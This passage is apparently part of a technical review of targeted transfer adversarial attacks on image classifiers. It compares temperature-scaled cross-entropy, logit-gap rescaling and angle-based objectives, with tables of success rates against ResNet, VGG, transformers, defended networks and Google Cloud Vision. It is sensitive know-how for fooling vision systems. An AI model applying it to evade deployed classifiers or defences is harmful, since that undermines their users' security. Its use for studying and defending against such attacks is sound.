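
The high-temperature limit contains the mean logit, which the Logit loss lacks. In feature space, the limit moves the image along W_t − W̄, where W̄ is the average of all the classes' weight vectors, while the Logit loss moves it along W_t. The two directions are nearly the same if W̄ is negligible compared with W_t. Weng and colleagues state a stronger condition, that the weight vectors sum to about zero, but don't report measuring it.

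Zhang and colleagues did measure a similar quantity, the sum of the logits. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, an image's 1,000 logits summed to 0.01 or 0.02 on average, although their absolute values summed to between 1,830 and 2,324. The sum of the logits varied by less than 0.01 from image to image. ResNet-152 and MobileNet-v2 gave similar results, and the sum was just as small on adversarial images made with three losses.

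The sum of the logits equals (Σ W_i)·φ(x) plus a constant. If this sum barely changes while the features vary from one photograph to the next, the mean logit should contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as the equivalence requires. The tests did not include Inception-v3, the fourth of the usual surrogates.

Theory partly explains the near-zero sum. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, so adding the same vector to every W_i does not change the training loss. For one training image, the gradient with respect to W_i is (p_i − y_i)φ(x), where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so gradient descent keeps Σ W_i at its initial value.

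Random starting weights centred on zero would already make W̄ short, because the average of 1,000 independent random vectors of similar length is about 3% as long as one of them. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero during training, shrinks W̄ further. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, show that a quantity conserved without weight decay gains an exponential factor with it, so a sum of weights that would otherwise stay constant decays exponentially, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used for a VGG-16, 100,000 steps would reduce the sum to about 37% of its starting value.

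Conservation alone cannot account for all the measurements. Zhang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks from starting weights centred on 5 instead of zero, and the logits still summed to about zero afterwards, so something must have removed the initial sum. Weight decay is the obvious candidate, but they say they have no clear explanation.

The argument also assumes that the surrogate was trained with ordinary gradient descent. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks or attention layers, apart from one trivial case. They did not report this test for a classification layer, so surrogates trained with Adam would need a separate check.

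### The temperature sweep

Weng and colleagues tried eight temperatures in their usual attack. The table gives targeted transfer rates after 300 iterations.

| T | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 42.7% | 4.6% | 18.4% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
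| 2 | 67.7% | 8.5% | 36.1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 12.2% | 47.5% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 11.6% | 46.2% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 11.4% | 44.8% | 11.4% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 10.7% | 44.7% | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 10.9% | 43.5% | 11.6% | 3.0% |

From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, raising T from 1 to 5 increased the transfer rate by 35 points. Raising T further to 100 lowered the rate by 5.5 points, to within half a point of the Logit loss. Across all twelve pairs of networks, T = 100 and the Logit loss never differed by more than 1.3 points, as expected from the equivalence. They also agree for Inception-v3, but its transfer rates are too low to make this a demanding test.

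The high-temperature limit itself gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues ran Relative Cross-Entropy on ResNet-50 for 200 iterations with a step of 4. It reached 70.2% on DenseNet-121 and 59.8% on VGG-16, compared with 38.2% and 26.5% for cross-entropy. On the surrogate, it reached 98.9%, slightly below cross-entropy's 100%.

An intermediate temperature thus beat the Logit loss by 6 points on the first pair. A plausible reason is that the loss with T = 5 still pushes high non-target logits down more than low ones, whereas the Logit loss lets the high ones rise along with the target logit. This fits the evidence that lowering the original class's logit a little helps. The 6-point advantage is modest compared with the gap between ordinary cross-entropy and either of these losses.

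It was even smaller in a broader test in Weng and colleagues' 2024 paper. They switched to the form of random resizing that shrinks the image back afterwards, and averaged success over sixteen networks, including the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Logit loss | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 58.8% | 57.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
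| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

On Google Cloud Vision, T = 5 had no advantage over the Logit loss. In a test with 100 images, using four surrogate models together, T = 5 succeeded on 15 and the Logit loss on 16.

### Direction or size

Weng and colleagues attribute the benefit of temperature to the size of the gradient. If cross-entropy stalls when the margin reaches some value v, dividing the logits by T should delay the stall until the margin reaches v times T. A plateau near 10 would move to about 50 at T = 5. In their plots for ResNet-50, the target logit and the margin kept rising at T = 5, and the curves at T = 20 and above closely resembled those of the Logit loss.

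The same paper attributes the similar results at T = 5 and T = 10 to the sign step, which ignores the size of the gradient. By that reasoning, the results at T = 1 and T = 5 should also be similar, but they differ by 35 points.

An untargeted experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the clearest evidence for direction. They attacked ResNet-50 for 20 iterations at several temperatures and recorded the average rank of the correct class afterwards:

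| T | 1/100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average rank | 77 | 347 | 394 | 492 | 753 | 947 | 988 | 1,000 |

In an untargeted attack, cross-entropy keeps a large gradient after it succeeds, because the probability of the correct class is then close to zero, not to one. Vanishing gradients therefore cannot easily explain why the rank went on rising between T = 1 and T = 8. Spreading the push over more classes is a better explanation. (One detail is unresolved: the margin loss scored 56 in this comparison but about 391 elsewhere in the paper.)

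Results at low temperatures suggest that the size of the gradient matters too, at least in targeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues included the Carlini–Wagner margin in one targeted comparison, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. They used it without a cut-off, so its gradient stayed the same size after the attack succeeded. The table compares their results with those of Weng and colleagues at T = 0.5.

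| Objective | To ResNet-50 | To VGG-16 | To Inception-v3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Margin (direction as T approaches 0) | 38.3% | 27.1% | 6.9% |
| T = 0.5 (Weng and colleagues) | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Cross-entropy (T = 1) | 15.7% | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Relative Cross-Entropy (very large T) | 45.5% | 39.8% | 8.9% |

The margin loss did more than twice as well as cross-entropy, which also suggests that concentrating on the strongest rival is not the only problem. At T = 0.5, the push is more concentrated on that rival than at T = 1 but less than under the margin loss, yet transfer was lower than under either. The two groups used different step sizes and numbers of iterations, but their cross-entropy results on these pairs differ by less than 3 points, so these settings are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap.

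Unlike the gradients of the low-temperature losses, the gradient of the margin loss does not fade. Fading matters if the attack does not normalise its momentum or if it runs into limited precision, and temperature affects when precision becomes a problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, the margin at which p_t rounds to exactly 1 is proportional to T. It is about 9 for T = 0.5 and 87 for T = 5.

The error bound that Yu and colleagues derived for targeted attacks also predicts that low temperatures are the risky ones, though it may exaggerate the damage. Its denominator contains (1 − p_t)/T, so the bound is lowest where this quantity is highest. With two classes and a margin of 10, the quantity peaks near T = 8 and is about 11,000 times smaller at T = 0.5 than at T = 1.

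Direction and size thus both appear to contribute, and the sweep cannot divide the credit between them.

### Why the best temperature varies

Attacks from ResNet-50 worked best at T = 5 or 10, but those from VGG-16 needed at least T = 20. At T = 5, the success rate of transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 was 7.0% after 100 iterations and 6.9% after 300, while at T = 20 it rose from 9.7% to 11.1%. With VGG-16, T = 5 seems only to delay the plateau of ordinary cross-entropy. Even the best temperature did not clearly improve on the Logit loss for VGG-16.

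Weng and colleagues suggest that, within a family of networks, those with fewer convolutional layers need a higher temperature. To test this they added two surrogates, ResNet-18 and VGG-19:

| Surrogate | Victim | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 26.0% | 63.6% | 66.9% | 64.2% | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | 24.6% | 61.6% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 58.5% |
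| VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | 1.3% | 8.7% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 12.3% |
| VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | 0.9% | 10.6% | 15.9% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 43.1% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 90.9% | 85.3% | 84.2% |

The best temperature was 10 for ResNet-18 and 5 for the deeper ResNet-50, and it was 50 for VGG-16 and 20 for the deeper VGG-19. These results agree with the suggestion, but they cover only two networks in each of two families, and the VGG-16 results at 20 and 50 differ by less than a point. Depth doesn't explain the difference between families. ResNet-18 has 17 convolutional layers on its main path and VGG-19 has 16, yet attacks using cross-entropy at T = 1 transferred to ResNet-50 for 26.0% of images when made on ResNet-18 and 1.3% when made on VGG-19.

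The last row of the table shows that the best temperature also depends on the victim. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the best temperature was 20 against ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but 10 against the closely related VGG-16, where a temperature of 10 beat the Logit loss by 9 points.

Differences in the scale of the logits on unaltered images seem too small to explain why the best temperature varies so much between networks. If one network's logits are twice as large as another's, it needs twice the temperature to produce the same probabilities. Weng and colleagues (2024) attribute the lack of a single best setting to differences in the spread of the logits, both between networks and between images. The measurements by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check. The standard deviation of the logits on unaltered images averaged 2.45 on ResNet-50, 2.50 on DenseNet-121 and 3.09 on VGG-16. A spread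 26% larger would raise the best temperature from 5 to about 6.3, well below 20. The networks may differ more once an attack has increased their logits, but neither group reports that comparison.

The target class also shifts the optimum. Weng and colleagues varied its rank in the surrogate's original predictions and measured transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Target's original rank | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 | Logit loss |
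|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2nd | 77.4% | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.7% |
| 10th | 58.6% | 88.7% | 87.8% | 83.2% |
| 200th | 26.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| 1,000th | 7.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 52.4% |

T = 5 worked best for easy targets and T = 10 for hard ones, and both always beat the Logit loss. The T = 1 results are well below those Zhao and colleagues reported for cross-entropy on the same pair, but the Logit-loss results nearly match, so the two sets of experiments probably ran cross-entropy differently. The size of the test set does not seem to matter, since T = 5 was the best of four settings on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images when the runner-up was the target.

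Whether T = 5 beats the Logit loss seems to depend on the input transformation as well as the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and random resizing as the transformation, the transfer success rate on DenseNet-121 was 7.8% at T = 5 and 13.9% under the Logit loss. Weng and colleagues then replaced random resizing with object-based diverse input (ODI), which paints the image onto a 3D object and renders it under varying conditions. With the same surrogate and weights, the rates became 79.5% at T = 5 and 71.1% under the Logit loss. Heavier transformations may keep the surrogate's probability for the target further from 1, so that a moderate temperature is enough, but Weng and colleagues did not track the probabilities under ODI.

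The effect of a constant T changes even during a single attack. Each rival's share of the push depends on the rivals' logits divided by T, so doubling every rival's logit changes the shares exactly as halving T would. An attack with T = 5 may begin by pushing almost evenly against 999 classes and end by concentrating on a few. How soon this happens depends on how fast the logits grow for that surrogate and image.

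## Rescaling the logits image by image, and using angles

With a fixed temperature, an attacker has to choose a value for each surrogate, and its effect still changes as the logits grow during the attack. Weng and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One divides the logits by a value recomputed at every iteration from the image's own logits. The other drops softmax and turns the image's feature vector toward the weight vector of the target class. In 2024 they added a divisor that also depends on the spread of the logits.

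### Dividing by the gap between the top two logits

At each iteration, the attack divides all the logits by the difference between the highest and the second-highest:

z̃_i = z_i / (z_(1) − z_(2))

It then computes ordinary cross-entropy on the rescaled logits z̃. The top two now always differ by exactly 1. Once the target leads, its probability is

p_t = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + Σ exp(z̃_i − z̃_t))

where the sum covers every rival except the strongest. All its terms are positive, so p_t stays below 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.731, however large the target's lead becomes. The factor 1 − p_t, which fades toward zero under ordinary cross-entropy, therefore stays above 0.269.

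In the earlier example, the target had a logit of 10 and its rivals had logits of 6, 3 and 1. Dividing by the gap of 4 gives rescaled logits of 2.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The target's probability is then 61%, and the three rivals receive 57%, 27% and 16% of the push, close to their shares at T = 5. Multiplying all four original logits by 10 would not change the rescaled logits or these percentages, because the gap would also grow tenfold.

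The divisor acts as a temperature that rises with the target's lead over its strongest rival. Suppose that late in an attack the target has a logit of 150, the strongest rival 50 and another rival 0. At T = 5, the strongest rival receives about 22,000 times as much of the push as the other rival. With the gap of 100 as the divisor, it receives only 1.6 times as much. As the gap grows, the push becomes more even, as it would at a very high temperature, where the loss acts nearly the same as the Logit loss. In Weng and colleagues' plots for ResNet-50, the target logit climbed to roughly 160 with the gap as the divisor and roughly 120 at T = 5.

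The difference-of-logits ratio also divides by a difference between logits, but it rescales a margin instead of the inputs to cross-entropy, and it needs the image's original label.

### When the gap closes, and when the gradient includes it

The divisor is close to zero when the top two logits are nearly equal, as can happen when the target overtakes the original class. An exact tie would cause division by zero. With a gap of 0.01, a class 0.5 below the second-highest contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The attack therefore raises the target relative to a single rival, as the Carlini–Wagner margin does, which soon separates the top two logits.

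The size of the gradient could cause more trouble, since it is inversely proportional to the gap. A step at a gap of 0.01 could have about a thousand times the weight of a step at a gap of 10. Dividing each gradient by its norm before adding it to the momentum removes this imbalance. Without that division, a single step at a near-tie could dominate the running total for the rest of the attack.

Until the target reaches the top two, the gap also depends little on the target and measures the original class's lead over the second-ranked class. This may be why the method does poorly when the target starts far down the surrogate's ranking.

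A more serious problem arises if the software differentiates through the divisor. With only two classes and the target ahead, the loss would then be log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.313, for any logits, so its gradient would be zero and the attack would stop.

With more classes, an attack that followed the loss's gradient would shrink the target's lead over its strongest rival. In the four-class example, the loss is 0.50. Raising the strongest rival's logit from 6 to 9 cuts the target's lead to 1 and lowers the loss to 0.31, while raising the target's logit from 10 to 12 increases the loss to 0.56.

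The remedy is to compute the gap, treat it as a constant for that iteration and differentiate only the logits it divides. Weng and colleagues do not state that they did this, but they almost certainly did, because a loss that penalised a growing lead could hardly have driven the target logit to 160. They also describe the method as computing the temperature adaptively, and they found its gradient directions very similar to those of a fixed temperature.

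### How well the gap replaces a hand-picked temperature

The table gives targeted transfer rates after 300 iterations with the usual combination of momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing.

| Surrogate | Victim | T = 5 | T = 20 | Gap | Logit loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 77.8% | 74.3% | 76.5% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 66.1% | 63.6% | 65.7% | 62.4% |
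| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 47.5% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 43.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 39.4% | 40.1% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 6.9% | 11.1% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 7.8% | 13.8% | 14.5% | 13.9% |

Rescaling by the gap came within about a point of T = 5 on the surrogates where that temperature works well, and it avoided the drop in success that T = 5 causes on VGG-16. It rarely beat the best fixed temperature by more than a few images in a thousand, so its value is that the attacker doesn't have to tune a temperature without access to the victim. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it differed from the Logit loss by at most 0.3 points.

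The gap was less convincing outside these pairs. In the 100-image test on Google Cloud Vision, it succeeded on 12 images, slightly fewer than T = 5 or the Logit loss. The differences are too small to rank the three, but they show no advantage for the gap. Between two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, the transfer rate after 20 iterations was 1.5% with the gap, 1.7% at T = 5 and 1.1% with either cross-entropy or the Logit loss.

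### Using the spread of all the logits

The gap depends on only two of the 1,000 logits. Weng and colleagues (2024) also accounted for the standard deviation σ of the logits across classes, which grows during an attack. The simplest version divides every logit by σ, but they found that this smooths the probabilities too much.

The excess seems to appear late in the attack. After the division, the logits always have a standard deviation of 1, so a rival two standard deviations above another always receives e², or 7.4, times as much of the push. At T = 5, the ratio depends on the original standard deviation, σ. It is only 2.7 on an unaltered image, where σ averages 2.45 on ResNet-50, but it rises to 55 if the attack raises σ to 10. Dividing by σ therefore smooths less than T = 5 at first and more once σ passes 5.

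The normalised version uses a different divisor:

z̃_i = z_i / s, where s = (z_(1) − z̄) / (σT)

Here z̄ is the mean logit. Without T, the fraction is the number of standard deviations by which the top logit exceeds the mean. Since an image's logits sum to nearly zero, z_(1) − z̄ nearly equals the top logit.

The divisor has T in its denominator, so T has the opposite effect to an ordinary temperature. Raising it makes the logits larger and concentrates the push on fewer rivals. On ResNet-50, where the top logit of an unaltered image averages 16.9, the divisor starts at about 6.9 for T = 1, 3.4 for T = 2 and 1.4 for T = 5. The starting value for T = 1 lies between 5 and 10, the two best fixed temperatures for attacks from that network.

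Unlike the other two divisors, the normalised divisor does not change when all the logits double. The gap and σ double, but the number of standard deviations stays the same, so the rescaled logits double and the push becomes more concentrated, as it does at a fixed temperature. The normalised divisor depends on the shape of the distribution, meaning how far the top logit stands out from the rest. With 1,000 classes, no logit can be more than √999, or about 31.6, standard deviations above the mean, so at T = 1 the method can never act like a temperature higher than that.

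Weng and colleagues compared the divisors with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged targeted success over sixteen networks:

| Objective | Average success |
|---|---:|
| Logit loss | 34.8% |
| Cross-entropy divided by σ | 36.3% |
| Cross-entropy divided by the gap | 37.1% |
| Cross-entropy at T = 5 | 37.3% |
| Normalised calibration | 37.8% |

Dividing the logits by σ ranked between the Logit loss and T = 5, as expected of an objective that spreads the push too evenly. Normalised calibration ranked first, but beat a fixed temperature by only half a percentage point, or about five images in a thousand. It also keeps a setting, T, so the attacker does not fully avoid choosing one.

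The sixteen networks include the surrogate, ResNet-50, on which the Logit loss succeeded 98.0% of the time. Leaving it out lowers the Logit loss's average to 30.6%. The differences between objectives would change little, because success on the surrogate is close to 100%.

### Maximising the cosine

The Logit loss can improve simply because the feature vector grows longer, without turning toward the target's weight vector. Weng and colleagues removed this possibility by dividing the target logit by the lengths of both vectors and dropping the constant b_t:

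L = −cos θ = −(W_t·φ(x)) / (‖W_t‖ ‖φ(x)‖)

Weng and colleagues call this angle-based calibration, and note that face-recognition systems often use similar classifiers. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for softmax over 1,000 classes. Even if the target class had a cosine of 1 and every other class had −1, the target's probability would be only 0.7%. They therefore left out softmax and the other classes, and maximised only the target's cosine.

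Write ŵ and φ̂ for the two vectors scaled to length 1. The direction in feature space that raises the cosine fastest is

(ŵ − cos θ · φ̂) / ‖φ‖

The gradient of the cosine with respect to the feature vector φ is at right angles to φ, so a small step along it turns φ without making it longer. Doubling φ leaves the cosine unchanged and halves this gradient, but the halving doesn't affect a sign step, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

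Suppose the target's weight vector is (1, 0) and the features are (3, 4), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The Logit loss moves the features along (1, 0), which increases the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. The angle objective moves them along (0.64, −0.48), so it also reduces the second feature, which has no effect on the target logit. If that feature was evidence for the original class, the original class's logit falls too. The angle objective can therefore lower other classes' logits without including them in the loss.

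Weng and colleagues motivate the method partly by noting that different classes have weight vectors of different lengths. This cannot explain the method's effect in a single-surrogate attack, because only the target's weight vector appears in the loss, and its length is a positive constant that the sign step discards. Any difference from the Logit loss must come from dividing by the length of the features.

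With ResNet-50 as the source model, the angle objective led early. After 20 iterations, 38.9% of its images transferred to DenseNet-121, compared with 33.3% for both T = 5 and the gap and 31.4% for the Logit loss. By iteration 300 its rate was 77.2%, about the same as for T = 5. Results from DenseNet-121 followed the same pattern, with 47.8% transferring to ResNet-50.

### The collapse on VGG-16

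With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the angle objective transferred to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 for 0.5% of images in each case, no better than plain cross-entropy and far below the Logit loss. Weng and colleagues say only that the failure needs further investigation.

The rates were already 0.4% and 0.6% after 20 iterations, so the attack did not start well and then stall. The objectives that do transfer from VGG-16 (the Logit loss, high temperatures and the gap) all keep rewarding a higher target logit, which the attack can raise by lengthening the feature vector. The angle objective does not reward length. Perhaps a perturbation built on VGG-16 must produce strong features as well as correctly aligned ones to transfer to another network. Measuring the length of φ(x) under each objective would be an easy first test, but Weng and colleagues do not report it.

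The weakness may be common to the whole VGG family. Adding the angle objective to cross-entropy at T = 5 on VGG-19 reduced transfer to ResNet-50 from 8.7% to 3.6%, and to VGG-16 from 90.5% to 82.7%. Most of the images still worked on the closely related VGG-16, so the combined attack had found a pattern that VGG networks share but ResNet-50 does not.

### Combining the objectives

The angle objective works best when combined with a temperature. The table gives transfer rates after 300 iterations for the angle alone and for three combinations.

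| Surrogate | Victim | Angle | T = 5 + angle | T = 20 + angle | Gap + angle |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 77.2% | 82.4% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 65.2% | 72.2% | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 11.1% | 13.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 61.9% | 50.9% | 52.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 39.3% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 44.5% |
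| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

When attacks were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, T = 5 and the angle each reached about 48% success alone and 61.9% together. That 14-point gain is larger than any difference between the Logit loss and the calibrated losses on that pair. The same combination also worked best with a deeper surrogate, ResNet-152, reaching 86.7% on ResNet-50 and 72.6% on DenseNet-121. Combining a fixed temperature with the gap added almost nothing, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the two methods having similar gradient directions.

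On VGG-16, adding cross-entropy with T = 20 or the gap fixed the angle objective's poor performance, but adding it with T = 5 did not. Weng and colleagues do not give a formula for the combined loss. If it is a sum, the size of each gradient matters even to a sign step, because the attack adds the two gradients before taking the sign. At T = 5, the cross-entropy gradient fades once the target is far enough ahead, so the angle objective then determines the direction of the step. At T = 20 the cross-entropy gradient fades much later, and with the gap it cannot fade in this way.

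Weng and colleagues recommend the gap if only one objective is used. For ResNet and DenseNet surrogates they prefer T = 5 combined with the angle, and for VGG and Inception surrogates they prefer the gap combined with either the angle or a temperature of 10 or 20. Getting the strongest results therefore again involves choosing a temperature to suit the surrogate's architecture, which the gap was meant to make unnecessary.

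### Trained generators and defended networks

The angle objective's ranking also depends on what the attacker optimises. Weng and colleagues trained generators, networks that learn to produce perturbations toward one target class for any image, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tested ten target classes on 49,950 other images. Averaged over the four victim networks, success was 76.0% with cross-entropy, 86.2% with the gap, 90.2% at T = 5 and 93.6% with the angle. On VGG-19, the angle reached 93.1% and T = 5 reached 86.7%, so VGG networks are not resistant to the angle objective as victims. Training a generator changes a network's weights instead of an image's pixels, so the arguments about sign steps do not directly apply.

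Against defended networks, the angle-based loss was the weakest of the calibrated losses. Weng and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s with protective training: one trained on pictures in altered artistic styles, one on mixtures of distorted copies (AugMix) and one on adversarial images. They also tested an ordinary ResNet-50 behind a purifier, which tries to remove perturbations. The table gives targeted success.

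| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | T = 5 | Gap | Angle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Altered styles | 65.9% | 85.6% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 81.1% |
| AugMix | 15.5% | 37.9% | 39.7% | 40.8% | 31.0% |
| Adversarial training | 3.5% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| Purifier | 7.8% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 13.5% | 6.2% |

The angle objective did worse than the Logit loss on all four, and worse than cross-entropy against the purifier. This would also fit the idea that feature length matters, since a perturbation that only just aligns the features may be more likely to fail when a defence weakens it. The experiment does not test that explanation.

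The choice of divisor mattered much less in untargeted attacks. On ImageNet, the transfer success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 85.2% to 87.4% with the gap and to 85.6% with the angle.

Some later work also aims to change where an image lies among a network's features, but by other means. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient* (2025) guides images into the target class's regions of the feature space and away from those of other classes. It also applies gradients from an untargeted attack during the optimisation, so that the targeted perturbation must succeed despite interference. It reports higher targeted transfer than earlier attacks that use this kind of interference. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues say that the newer objectives for transfer attacks focus mainly on features.

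## Why a high target logit on one network often fails on another

Nearly every objective described so far makes the surrogate assign almost all images to the target class, but success on other networks ranges from over 80% to almost nothing. Weng and colleagues (2024) tested the Logit loss on ten convolutional networks, five transformer-based ones and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations. They used their usual 300-iteration attack, with the random resizing that shrinks the image back afterwards. The table gives targeted success on ten of the sixteen networks.

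| Tested on | Built on ResNet-50 | Built on DenseNet-121 | Built on Inception-v3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 55.7% | 4.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.3% | 98.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG-16 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 3.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 30.7% | 20.8% | 98.7% |
| Inception-v4 | 23.9% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 16.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| Xception | 13.1% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| LeViT | 13.1% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
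| PiT | 6.8% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| ViT | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Of 1,000 images built on ResNet-50, 813 succeeded on DenseNet-121 and 7 on ViT. The rates also depend on the input transformation. With the original form of random resizing, only 9.2% of the ResNet-50 images succeeded on Inception-v3.

Transfer success depends on the direction, with a rate of 30.7% from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 but only 4.0% from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50. Similarity between the networks cannot alone explain this difference, because a simple similarity measure would give the same value in both directions. The main reason is that Inception-v3 is a weak surrogate. ResNet-50 is not an especially hard victim, since 55.7% of the images built on DenseNet-121 succeeded on it. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for untargeted attacks, in which images built on Inception-v3 fooled a ViT much less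 often than images built on the ViT fooled Inception-v3.

### What the objective leaves open

The Logit loss falls whenever a change to the pixels moves the surrogate's feature vector φ(x) along the target class's weight vector W_t. An image has far more colour values than the surrogate has features, so many different perturbations raise the target logit by about the same amount. Some add patterns that other networks also associate with the target class, while others add patterns that only the surrogate responds to. Both kinds lower the loss by about the same amount, so minimising it doesn't favour the shared patterns.

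The victim has its own features φ′(x) and its own weight vector W′_t. Because each network learned its features separately, the entries of φ(x) may have no counterparts in φ′(x). A perturbation transfers only if the same pixel changes also raise W′_t·φ′(x) enough.

A linear approximation shows how much can go missing. Let g be the gradient of the surrogate's target logit with respect to the pixels, and h the gradient of the victim's. A sign step of size α changes the two logits by

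surrogate: α Σ_j |g_j|

victim: α Σ_j h_j·sign(g_j)

Each pixel change raises the target logit on the surrogate, but it raises the victim's only where the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it where they differ. If all the entries of h are equally large and the signs agree for 60% of them, the victim's target logit rises by only 20% of what a direct attack would achieve. At 50% agreement, it does not rise. The sign step also ignores the size of each gradient entry, so weak responses peculiar to the surrogate can make up much of the perturbation.

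The approximation holds only for small steps, but it explains why a high target logit on the surrogate does not guarantee a high one on the victim. Once the attack can gain no more from the patterns that both networks respond to, it can still raise the surrogate's logit through patterns that do not affect the victim.

### Leaving one region and entering another

An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the victim's region for the original class, while a targeted attack has to push it into the region for the target class. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, argue that a successful targeted image must lie in a small region that several networks all assign to the target. This makes targeted attacks much more sensitive to differences between surrogate and victim. With only two classes, leaving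 one region means entering the other, and, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out, the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears.

ResNet-50's top logit averages 16.9, and its logits have a standard deviation of 2.45. If the other logits are normally distributed around zero, the runner-up is roughly 8 and a randomly chosen target is near 0. An untargeted attack then has to close a gap of about 9, while a targeted attack has to close a gap of about 17 and keep every other class below the target.

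Two networks can also have similar boundaries around a class but assign different labels to inputs beyond them. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that different networks learn similar decision boundaries, but also reports that targeted examples do not keep their target labels on other networks. Suppose a perturbation aimed at "church" lowers the victim's logit for "bulbul" by 10 and raises "church" by 3 and "jay" by 4. The victim may well misclassify the image, which counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but it will not predict "church".

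### Does architecture explain the failures?

Convolutional networks and transformers process images differently, and the lowest rates in the table are for transformers. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) suggests that attacks transfer poorly to transformers partly because the attacks overfit the assumptions built into one architecture. The paper bases this interpretation on its results but does not test it separately.

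Some comparisons support a role for architecture. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found strong untargeted transfer within families, for example from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 and from a small ViT to a larger one. Wu, Ou and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*. They used cross-entropy to build targeted images on six convolutional networks at once, then tested them on three versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The version with a ResNet-50 image encoder assigned 16.3% of the images to the target class, compared with 2.0% and 3.2% for the two versions with a ViT encoder. All three learned the same task, so the image encoder is the most obvious difference, although the models also differ in size.

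Individual architectural components predict transfer poorly. Filters of several sizes don't explain what sets Inception-v3 apart, because Inception-v4 also has them, yet only 7.1% of the images built on Inception-v3 worked on it, compared with 23.9% of those built on ResNet-50. Skip connections don't explain which victims are easy to fool either. The ResNet-50 images produced the target label 65.4% of the time on VGG-16, which has no skip connections, and 13.1% of the time on Xception, which does.

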